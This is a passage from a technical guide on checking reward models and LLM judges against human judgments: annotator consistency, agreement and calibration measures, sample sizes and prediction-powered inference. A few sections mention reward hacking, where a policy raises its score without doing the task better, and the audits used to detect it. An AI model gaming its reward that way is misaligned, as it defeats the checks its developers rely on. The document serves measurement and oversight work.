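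Most comparisons went to only one labeler. Where enough labels were available, taking the most common answer from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Without discussion, the researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time even on the easiest comparisons. When they discussed comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. Some of that gain may come from noticing errors and some from people deferring to a confident colleague, so judges in a check should record their answers before any discussion.

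Monitoring annotators is hard because people can disagree for good reasons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who judges a share of items carefully and labels the rest at random. They calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level, even under optimistic assumptions. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would be redoing a large part of the work.

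Their alternative is to give the same annotator some items twice and see if the answers match. The probability of a match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the share of carefully judged items on which the second answer is no better than a coin flip. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches their own answers 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items matches 86% of the time. An expert's labels separate the two much less clearly. If both the expert and a careful annotator would pick the more popular output 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs. The annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees with the expert on 64%.

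Repeated items can show that a judge is guessing, but not that they are using the wrong standard. A judge who always picks the longer answer without reading it would have a perfect consistency score. A human check therefore also needs expert-reviewed items to detect a misunderstanding that the judges share.

### When to run a check

Fixed time intervals, such as once a month, suit a deployed system because its users and prompts can change even when nobody is training the policy. They are less useful during training, since a policy may change more in one day of training than in months of deployment. A developer can instead run a check after a set amount of optimization. Checks spaced evenly on the √KL scale that Gao and colleagues used would come at KL values of, for example, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The right KL range differs between reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

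Some reward systems now change faster than people can check them. In *EvoRS*, an AI agent considers revising the reward system every five training steps and uses an automatic comparison on recent outputs to decide whether to keep the revision. Human judges could test only a few of those versions, so the developer would have to save both the policy and the reward system at each point people will check.

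A check before release should use the policy, prompts and value of n that the developer intends to ship. It can catch problems that appeared after the last check during training, but there may be little time left to fix them. A change to the judge model, its prompt or the labeling guidelines is also a good reason to run a check before the next scheduled one.

### Re-judging a fixed set of old pairs

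If agreement falls between two rounds, the developer needs to know whether the outputs changed or the judges' standard did. The developer can check this by having people judge a fixed set of old pairs again in every round, mixed with new pairs so that the judges can't tell which are old. The table shows an illustrative first round and three possible results in a later one.

| Round | Agreement on fixed pairs | Agreement on fresh pairs | Most likely source of the change |
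|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 70% | |
| Later, case A | 70% | 61% | The outputs |
| Later, case B | 62% | 61% | The judges, their instructions or a changed reward model |
| Later, case C | 62% | 70% | A reward model retrained on newer outputs |

In case A, the reward model still agrees with people on the old pairs, so the problem is probably in the new ones. Either the policy or the prompts could be responsible. To separate their effects, the developer can have the current policy answer the old prompts and ask people to judge those answers too. Bai and colleagues found that the prompts can account for much of an apparent problem.

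In case B, if the reward model's weights and instructions haven't changed, it should rank the fixed pairs as before, so the fall must come from the people judging them or from chance. If the reward model is new, the developer can run the old version on the fixed pairs and compare both versions with the latest human verdicts, which takes no extra human work. If, for example, the old version still agrees with 71% of those verdicts and the new one with 62%, the new reward model is the likely cause.

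Case C may be harmless. A reward model retrained on recent outputs can get worse at ranking outputs that the policy no longer produces. This decline becomes a problem if the developer later uses the reward model to score older data.

Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier form of this method to watch for "labeler drift". In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same imitation-trained model and the human-written ones, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. Those rates stayed roughly constant, within noise. A fixed set repeats the exact pairs, not just the type of comparison, and is also used to track agreement with the reward model.

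The fixed set has to stay out of the reward model's training data, or agreement on it will be too high. Judges may remember pairs they have seen before, so it is safer to keep a larger set and use a random subset in each round. The inference in case A is also uncertain. New judges might dislike a style that appears only in the fresh outputs, so a change of judges could lower agreement on the fresh pairs without affecting the old ones. The two outputs in each fresh pair may also be more alike than before, which lowers agreement even if the reward model is as good as it was. Having several people judge some pairs from each set can show whether the fresh pairs are harder for people too. The fall from 70% to 61% is meaningful only if the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

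### How thin published checks can be

Recent papers often use LLMs for most of the judging and people for spot checks. In *EvoRS*, a panel of three LLMs ranked 480 groups of four responses, while people ranked 20 groups. The LLMs agreed with one another on 84% of pairs, but people agreed with the panel's consensus on only 71%. The rewards being tested also came from an LLM, so some of their agreement with the panel may reflect preferences that LLMs share with one another but not with people.

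A separate audit in *EvoRS* looked for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. People labeled 60 outputs, and their majority verdict matched two LLM auditors 90% and 88% of the time. This supports using the auditors to detect the tricks on the list they were given. But the team compiled that list from outputs of the untrained policy, and the auditors were not allowed to add to it, so the audit could miss any new trick that training produced.

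*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small check by three non-experts recruited internally. They compared answers from before and after training, with the sources hidden and the order randomized, and could choose a tie. The paper says the check was not meant to be a statistically powered evaluation. The check tests the trained policy as a whole and does not show how well the reward ranks individual outputs.

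The human study in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, by Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), is even more limited. The team trained image generators to render requested text correctly, with a reward from software that reads the text in each image. Human judgments were worth collecting because automatic scores could conflict. In one setting, an existing training method raised the text score by 58% over the original model's but lowered a separate score for how well images matched their prompts by 22%. One annotator, who was also an author, judged text accuracy and visual quality separately for images from the first 30 prompts in the test set, and could choose a tie. The new method was competitive on text accuracy and generally won on visual quality.

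Asking the two questions separately was sensible, because the reward measured only the text. But an author has a stake in the result, and the published protocol doesn't mention hiding the methods or randomizing their order. With one annotator, the study couldn't measure disagreement between people. With 30 prompts, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about 18 points in either direction. A random sample of prompts would also have been safer than the first 30; the study of stated values drew 60 of its 500 scenarios at random. Han and colleagues used more than 1,500 GPU-hours for each full training sweep, so a second annotator and a few hundred more comparisons would have added little to the cost.

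## Measuring agreement between the reward model and people

A check gives the developer a list of output pairs, each with a human choice and two reward-model scores. The developer then needs to summarize how well the choices match the scores. Suppose the list has 400 pairs, each judged by one person, and people chose the higher-scoring output in 272 of them. Each common measure of agreement describes a different aspect of this result.

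### Agreement rate and kappa

The reward model agrees with people on 272 of 400 pairs, or 68%. The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 73%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If they come from 40 prompts with ten pairs each, the errors may cluster, because a reward model that overrates one bad answer will get several of that prompt's pairs wrong. A correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same prompt would widen the interval to about 62% to 74%.

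The agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether the two outputs were almost the same or one of them was dangerous. It also depends on how hard the pairs are. When Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models, they kept only the comparisons on which a labeler was fairly confident. They set each labeler's confidence threshold at a level where they expected the remaining choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. A reward model will usually score higher on a filtered set like this than on all comparisons, so agreement rates from the two kinds of set aren't comparable.

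Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often the reward model and the people use each label. If the labels are "left" and "right" and the order on screen is random, both choose "left" about half the time and chance agreement is 50%. With an observed agreement rate of 0.68, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. Kappa here only rescales the agreement rate, so it adds no information.

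Kappa is more useful when the labels are meaningful. Suppose each of the 400 pairs contains one output from a new policy and one from an old policy, and the people and the reward model each prefer the new policy's output in 320 pairs. If the reward model's 80 exceptions were unrelated to the people's, we would expect both to prefer the new output in 256 pairs and the old output in 16, for a total of 272 agreements, the same number as in the example. With "new" and "old" as the labels, chance agreement is therefore 68% and kappa is zero. The reward model's rankings reflect people's overall preference for the new policy, but they are no better than chance at identifying the pairs where people prefer the old one.

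The same 400 verdicts give a kappa of 0.36 or 0, depending on the labels. Kappa can also change between rounds because one policy starts to win more often, even if the agreement rate stays the same. Developers who report kappa should say which labels they used and how often the reward model and the people chose each one.

### Rank correlation

If people rank several outputs for each prompt, a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau can compare their order with the reward model's. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five outputs form ten pairs, so rankings for 40 prompts give 400 pairs. If 272 of those pairs are in the same order and 128 are in the opposite order, the average tau is (272 − 128) / 400, or 0.36. Without ties, tau equals twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the two measures give the same information.

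Spearman's correlation gives more weight to large displacements. With n outputs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an output's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Both correlations treat the top and bottom of the ranking alike, but best-of-n selection uses only the top. Suppose a reward model ranks ten outputs correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 80% of the pairs correctly, and its tau is 0.60 and its Spearman correlation 0.45, but best-of-10 returns the worst output. If the reward model instead puts the best output last and ranks the other nine correctly, all three figures are the same, but best-of-10 returns the second-best output. A developer who uses the scores for selection therefore also needs the win rate of the top pick.

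An LLM judge's correlation with people can depend on whether it scores outputs separately or compares them. In *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), judges assessed videos of robots at work, and their pairwise choices correlated better with human experts' rankings than their separate scores from 1 to 5 did. In the team's AI-labeled training data, the scores and the pairwise choices gave opposite orders for about 20% of pairs. The team removed all these reversals by adjusting the scores to fit the pairwise choices. This made the labels consistent, but an adjusted score is still wrong if the pairwise choice behind it was wrong. When checking a judge against people, the developer should collect its verdicts in the form that training or selection will use.

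### Ranking outputs is different from ranking policies

Developers also average a reward model's scores to decide which of two policies is better. How often the reward model agrees with people on individual outputs poorly predicts whether that decision will be right.

Suppose people would rate policy A's answers 6 out of 10 on average and policy B's answers 5. Policy B puts headings in every answer, policy A never uses them, and the reward model's score is the human rating plus 2 points for headings. Within each policy, the reward model orders every pair of answers as people would, so agreement on those pairs is 100%. But its average score is 6 for policy A and 7 for policy B, so it ranks the policies in the wrong order.

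A reward model can also agree poorly with people on individual pairs but still rank policies correctly. Suppose another reward model has no bias towards either policy but makes large random errors, with a standard deviation three times that of the quality of one policy's answers. It agrees with people on only about 60% of pairs from the same policy, but its errors nearly cancel when averaged over 1,000 answers per policy. If the policies' average ratings differ by 1 point and ratings within each policy have a standard deviation of 1, the reward model will almost always rank the policies correctly.

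Stiennon and colleagues compared measures of summary quality using only pairs from a single policy at a time, so that differences between policies wouldn't affect the result. This is a sensible way to study how well a measure ranks individual outputs, but it can't detect whether the measure favors one policy's style. Checking whether the scores rank policies correctly requires human comparisons between policies, and the sample size depends partly on the number of policies. With four policies, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking exactly, even if people judged thousands of outputs from each.

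### The human ceiling

No reward model can always agree with individual people if they disagree with one another. The highest possible agreement rate is called the human ceiling, and we can estimate it from how often two people agree.

Suppose that on every pair, each labeler has the same probability q of choosing the output that most people would prefer. Two labelers agree if they both choose that output or both choose the other one, so their agreement rate is

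a = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

In the final evaluations by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. If each labeler independently picks the majority's choice with the same probability on every comparison, that probability is about 84%. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would therefore agree with a single labeler at that rate.

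The calculation assumes that there are two options and no ties, that labelers choose independently, and that q is the same for every pair. The last assumption is the least realistic, since some pairs are harder than others. At the other extreme, suppose everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the other 54%. Two labelers would still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.27), but the ceiling would also be 73%, because no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give ceilings between 73% and 84%.

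Majority votes can help locate the ceiling within that range. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Labelers also agreed with one another 72% of the time, so if all pairs were equally hard, the majority should have reached about 78%. With the extreme mixture, voting shouldn't have helped at all, since the majority on an evenly split pair is still random. The ceiling for these summaries was therefore probably near the upper end of the range. Other tasks may have a different mix of easy and hard pairs.

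In the example of 400 pairs, 68% agreement is closer to the ceiling than it looks. If labelers agree with one another 73% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, the reward model matches the majority view about 77% of the time, and a typical labeler matches it about 84% of the time. A reward model fitted to one labeler's habits could exceed the ceiling with that labeler, but it would be predicting one person's taste.

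A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. On pairs of summaries from a small imitation-trained model, labelers agreed with one another 68.6% of the time, while the larger reward model agreed with them 70.8% of the time. This is possible because the reward model learns from many labelers, whose individual errors partly cancel.

### Separating worse scores from harder pairs

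Comparisons of human agreement rates need standard errors. The summarization labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it doesn't show that the labelers followed the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

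Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement on summaries from a policy before and after they optimized it with human feedback. The table gives percentages, and each ± is one standard error. The last column compares the reward model with the majority choice of at least three labelers.

| Source of both summaries | Two labelers | Reward model and one labeler | Reward model and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
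| Imitation-trained policy | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 77.8 ± 10.0 |
| Policy trained with human feedback | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 75.0 ± 9.8 |

The reward model's agreement with individual labelers fell by 7.4 points on optimized outputs, about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This drop alone isn't clear evidence that the reward model was worse at ranking those outputs, because agreement between labelers fell by even more, 10.4 points. If we take both figures at face value and assume that pairs within each set were equally hard, the ceiling on agreement with individual labelers fell from about 82% to 73%, while the reward model's agreement with the majority view fell only from about 81% to 77%. Most of the decline would then be due to pairs that people also found hard to judge.

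There is too little data to confirm this. The 95% interval for the fall in agreement between labelers is roughly −2 to 23 points, which includes no fall. On the optimized summaries, the interval for labeler agreement corresponds to a ceiling of 50% to 83%. The majority column would be the most direct evidence, but its standard errors of about 10 points suggest that it rests on only around 20 pairs. One label per comparison was reasonable for collecting training data, but a human check needs enough pairs from each policy it compares, with two or more labels per pair, to tell a worse reward model from harder pairs.

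### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

A developer may also want to know whether a reward model or LLM judge is good enough to replace a human labeler. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that an agreement rate or kappa can't settle this because there is no established value that counts as sufficient. Their test compares the model with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least three annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and works as follows when the labels are choices between two outputs:

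1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. The resulting proportions are the two advantage probabilities.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's advantage probability, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to see if the model's probability is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
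4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure).
5. Calculate the share of annotators against whom the model wins. If it is at least half, the model passes.

Suppose the model and one annotator tie on 70 of 100 items, the model is closer to the other annotators on 14, and the annotator is closer on 16. Their advantage probabilities are 84% and 86%. With a margin of 10 points, the p-value is about 0.07 before the correction, so the model doesn't win against this annotator. With 200 items and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.02, so a model can fail just because the sample is small.

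To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues average each model's advantage probability over all annotators. This figure is easy to misread because it counts ties in the model's favor. In the example, 84% means the model did at least as well as the person on 84% of items, but it did better on only 14% and tied on the other 70%.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of LLM and prompt passed the test. The test corrects for comparing an LLM with several annotators but not for searching for the best LLM and prompt, so a developer who tries many judges should retest the best one on new items.

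The test needs many labels from each annotator, but preference datasets often come from large pools of people who each judge only a few pairs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three researchers behind the earlier test, designed a version for such data in *ALTRA-TEST*. The AltRA-Test measures whether a panel's labels become less consistent when the model's label replaces one human label per item.

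The test measures consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, but it also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. The test draws a random sample of items with replacement and picks three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times to measure how much the change in alpha varies by chance. The model passes if alpha falls by less than an allowed margin in at least 95% of the samples. For panels of three, the default margin is one tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha).

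In the example, suppose three people had judged each of the 400 pairs and agreed with one another 73% of the time, with chance agreement at 50%. Alpha for the human panel would be about 0.46. If the reward model replaces one person, one of the three pairings is still between two people, who agree 73% of the time. The other two pair a person with the reward model, and they agree 68% of the time. Average agreement falls to 69.7% and alpha to 0.39. The drop of 0.067 is larger than the margin of 0.054, so the reward model fails. To pass, it would need to agree with people at least 69% of the time, and somewhat more to allow for chance variation.

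The pass mark falls when people disagree more. If people agreed with one another only 60% of the time, the reward model would need 54% agreement by the same calculation, before allowing for chance. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2.

That rules out much of the preference data developers would want to use. In the study, most datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, and one set of comparisons between generated images had an alpha of 0.12. With two equally common options, an alpha of 0.12 corresponds to 56% agreement between people and a ceiling of at most 67%, so a pass on such data would be weak evidence that the reward model matches human preferences.

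Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs as judges on 20 datasets. Of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed the test with the default prompt and 95 passed with each judge's best prompt. No judge passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though agreement among people was high, with an alpha of 0.90. One image-recognition dataset had known answers, so the researchers could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

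About 100 items were often enough, though the simulations showed that tasks with only two labels need more. Neither test can reveal a mistake that the model shares with the human annotators, because both tests use the annotators as the standard. A pass also applies only to the kind of items in the sample, so a reward model that passes on random outputs could still fail on its own best-of-n picks.

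### Checking whether the scores are calibrated

To check the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives, a developer sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of pairs on which people agreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |average prediction − agreement rate|.

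The table splits the 400 example pairs into five bins. For simplicity, every prediction is at the middle of its bin.

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Agreements | Agreement rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56.0% | 1.0 |
| 65% | 100 | 66 | 66.0% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 80 | 58 | 72.5% | 2.5 |
| 85% | 70 | 54 | 77.1% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 50 | 38 | 76.0% | 19.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 4.75%, close to the 3.6% or so that a perfectly calibrated reward model would have in a sample of this size because agreement rates vary by chance. But when the reward model is 95% confident, people agree with it only 76% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 88%. Confidence this high comes from large gaps in score, which have the most influence on reinforcement learning. The developer should therefore look at the individual bins, especially the most confident one,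 and use the same bins in every round.

ECE also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are informative. A reward model that predicted 68% for every pair would have an ECE of zero here, although it couldn't separate easy pairs from hard ones. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people agreed and 0 if they didn't. The constant prediction has a Brier score of 0.218, where lower is better. The reward model in the table has 0.217, so its overconfidence cancels almost all the benefit of distinguishing between pairs. Replacing each prediction with its bin's observed agreement rate would lower the score to 0.211.

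Calibration can also change during training, as the policy produces new outputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked calibration in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* while training a small language model to solve math problems. Their reward came from a larger model that estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then kept the adjustment fixed. During training, they also checked every answer against an answer key that had no effect on the reward.

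On 25,600 answers from the policy during training, the reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for a standard LLM judge built on the same underlying model. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. Reward hacking would be expected to push the average above true accuracy, so this is good evidence against it in this run.

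The calibration didn't carry over to harder problems. In another run, using only problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the average predicted probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A randomly chosen correct answer still had an 89% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen wrong one, so checking the rankings alone would not have revealed the overconfidence. On programming tasks, 74% of the answers that the unadjusted model scored above 0.9 were correct. Fitting the adjustment on 100 programming answers instead of math answers reduced the expected calibration error on those tasks from 0.142 to 0.090, so new kinds of task may need their own labels.

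Better calibration also didn't clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the new reward scored 76.8% on a standard math test, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the LLM judge, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.5 to 3.1 points. Each result came from a single training run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the reward model.

Agnihotri and Kapoor checked their reward model against an answer key rather than human preferences. A key can be used to label 25,600 answers consistently and at almost no cost. With people, the developer could afford to check only a small sample at each stage of training, and disagreement among them would limit how well the reward model could score. If 84% of people prefer the more popular output in every pair, even a reward model that predicts that rate exactly has a Brier score of about 0.135, well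 above the 0.077 measured against the key.

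## Detecting change from a small human sample

In most human checks, people judge only a few hundred comparisons per round. With so few, chance alone can move the agreement rate by several percentage points. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance how large a fall would matter, and check whether the sample is large enough to detect it. Using the reward model's own scores alongside the human verdicts can make the estimate from a small sample more precise, but only if the scores predict those verdicts well.

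### How many comparisons a claim of drift needs

A test's significance level is the chance that it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size. Common choices are 5% and 80%. To compare agreement rates p₁ and p₂ from two rounds, each round then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a rise as well as a fall, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power.

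| Fall in agreement | Pairs needed per round |
|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 90 |
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% to 68% | 8,400 |

Detecting a fall in agreement half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. With 100 pairs per round, a developer would miss a fall from 70% to 60% about two times in three. Finding no significant change in such a small check is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is stable. Even if both rounds show 70% agreement, the true rate could have moved by about 13 points in either direction.

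If agreement was stable over several earlier rounds, the developer can pool them into one large baseline. The new round then needs only about 170 pairs to detect a fall from 70% to 60%, because nearly all the chance variation comes from the new round.

Judging the same pairs again takes fewer comparisons than judging a new sample. Suppose 15% of the pairs go from agreement to disagreement and 5% go the other way. About 155 pairs are enough to detect this 10-point fall in agreement, since the pairs that stay the same add no noise. But a fixed set can't reveal a fall caused by new outputs, so detecting one still takes the larger new sample. These figures assume independent pairs, so they are usually too low if many pairs share a prompt.

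### False alarms from repeated tests

If a developer runs one independent test a month at the 5% level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing twelve types of prompt separately within a single check carries the same risk.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each must be significant at the 0.42% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This reduces power, so detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 620 pairs per round instead of 350. A less strict remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits a developer who tests many types of prompt and has the resources to investigate a few that turn out to be fine.

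After a first alarm, a developer can also collect a second, independent sample and claim drift only if both samples show it at the 5% level. The chance of a false claim is then at most 0.25% per round, or about 3% over twelve rounds. Most rounds need no second sample, so this adds little extra work. But if each test has 80% power, both will detect a real change only 64% of the time.

Comparisons of every new round with the same first round are not independent pieces of evidence. If agreement in the first round was high by luck, every later round will look like a decline.

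False alarms also become more common if the developer tests the results as they arrive and stops at the first significant test. With ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests allow for this, and one kind uses an e-value, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, the e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A developer who raises an alarm only at 20 can therefore look at the results as often as they like.

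### Combining human verdicts with reward-model scores

Developers often want to know a new policy's win rate against the old one. They can predict it without collecting human verdicts by averaging the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the new output over thousands of pairs. This average is precise, but it includes any bias in the reward model. Estimating the win rate from a few hundred human verdicts avoids that bias, though the estimate is much less precise.

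Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines the two. It estimates the win rate as

θ̂ = (average prediction on N unlabeled pairs) + (average residual on n labeled pairs).

A pair's residual is the human verdict minus the prediction, where the verdict is 1 if the person prefers the new output and 0 otherwise. The average residual estimates the reward model's bias, and adding it removes that bias. The 95% confidence interval is

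θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ_r²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the residuals and σ_f that of the predictions. When N is much larger than n, the second term almost disappears. The width then depends mainly on how closely the predictions match individual verdicts.

For example, suppose a reward model predicts an average win rate of 0.62 on 10,000 pairs. People judge 300 other pairs, chosen at random, and the mean residual is −0.10. The corrected win rate is 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.45, their mean has a standard error of 0.45/√300, or 0.026, and the 95% interval is about 0.47 to 0.57. This interval includes 0.5, so the developer can no longer be confident that people prefer the new policy.

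The mean residual also tests the reward model for bias. Here it is 3.8 standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between predictions and verdicts. With the same standard deviation, a sample of about 160 would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 10 points, and a sample of about 640 would have the same chance of detecting a bias of 5 points.

A mean residual far from zero shows that the reward model is biased now, but the bias may have been there from the start. To claim drift, the developer also needs a mean residual from an earlier round. If that round also had 300 verdicts and its mean residual was zero, the change of 0.10 would be 2.7 standard errors from zero. That is still good evidence of drift, but it is weaker than the evidence of current bias, where the mean residual is 3.8 standard errors from zero.

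The method assumes nothing about the reward model's accuracy, but it does assume that the labeled and unlabeled pairs are random samples from the same population and that the reward model wasn't trained on the labeled pairs. So if the policy or the prompts have changed since last month, it isn't safe to correct this month's predictions with last month's residuals.

### How much labeling the scores save

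In this example, the scores help only a little. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 300 verdicts combined with the scores give an interval about as narrow as 370 verdicts alone would. With a worse reward model, the plain formula can produce a wider interval than the human verdicts alone.

A later version of the method, known as PPI++, avoids this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

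θ̂ = (average verdict) + λ × (average prediction on unlabeled pairs − average prediction on labeled pairs).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the reward model. The best λ depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the verdicts, which the developer can estimate from the labeled pairs. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues explain in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that the best λ makes the interval at least as narrow as one from human labels alone. This guarantee holds only for large samples, because the estimate of λ is uncertain in small ones.

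*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a simple rule for how much human labeling an automatic score saves when comparing two translation systems on the same inputs. If unlabeled items far outnumber labeled ones, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the two systems' difference in human score and their difference in automatic score. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.3 saves 9%. Because the correlation is squared, an automatic score that consistently rates the worse system higher saves as much as one that gets the order right. A large saving is therefore not evidence that a reward model ranks outputs as people do.

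The rule also shows that reward-model scores hardly help measure the agreement rate itself. In the earlier example of 400 pairs, the correlation between the reward model's confidence and whether people agreed with it was about 0.16, so using the scores would save less than 3% of the labels. A developer who wants to detect a fall in agreement therefore still needs roughly the sample sizes in the table above.

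Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the savings on 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had marked whether the agent's behavior posed a security risk. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5% of the conversations as risky, while the experts flagged 52.5%, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59. The team repeatedly hid all but 100 expert labels and estimated the share of risky conversations. With PPI++, the estimates were as precise as about 143 expert labels would give alone, close to the 140 that the rule gives after allowing for the limited number of unlabeled conversations. The intervals contained the true share about as often as they should, despite the judge's 13-point bias.

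Results were less encouraging on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 414 to 494 votes for each of three matchups between Claude Opus 4 and another model. They kept a random 10% of the votes as labels, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge every comparison, and tried to estimate Claude's win rate among all the votes. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

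Intervals based only on the LLM judge's verdicts should have contained the true win rate 90% of the time. In three of the six combinations of judge and matchup, they never contained it. When GPT-5.2 judged the matchup with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the intervals nearly always contained the true win rate because the judge's errors in the two directions happened to cancel. Nobody could have told these cases apart without human votes.

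With PPI++, the intervals contained the true win rate close to 90% of the time in every case. But they were 27 to 30 points wide, while a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges saved little or no labeling. Chen and colleagues' estimates of judge accuracy imply correlations with the human votes of only about 0.14 to 0.47. At those correlations, even a perfectly chosen weight would have saved only 2% to 22% of the labels, and estimating the weight from fewer than 50 votes could easily cancel that saving. The original method, which doesn't use a weight, did worse, with intervals 35 to 44 points wide.

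Chen and colleagues also tested the Rogan-Gladen correction, an older method from medical testing. It estimates the judge's accuracy separately for comparisons where people prefer the first model and those where they prefer the second, then uses both accuracies to estimate the true win rate from the judge's verdicts. The calculation divides by the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. For a weak judge, this divisor is close to zero, so the division magnifies small errors, and the intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

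### Choosing which items people label

A reward model may predict verdicts well on factual questions and poorly on open-ended ones. Stratified sampling takes advantage of this difference. The developer sorts the items into groups in advance, has people label a fixed number from each, applies the correction within each group and averages the results, weighting each group by its true share. Fisch and colleagues also give each group its own λ, so the scores can count heavily in groups where they are accurate and very little in the others.

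The best allocation gives more labels to groups that are large or have widely varying residuals. Suppose factual and open-ended questions each make up half the traffic, with residual standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. Of 300 labels, about 86 should go to the factual questions and 214 to the open-ended ones. This gives the same precision as about 355 labels split evenly. In the study of agent conversations, Martinon and colleagues grouped the data by five application areas, which raised the effective sample size of 100 labels from 143 to 157.

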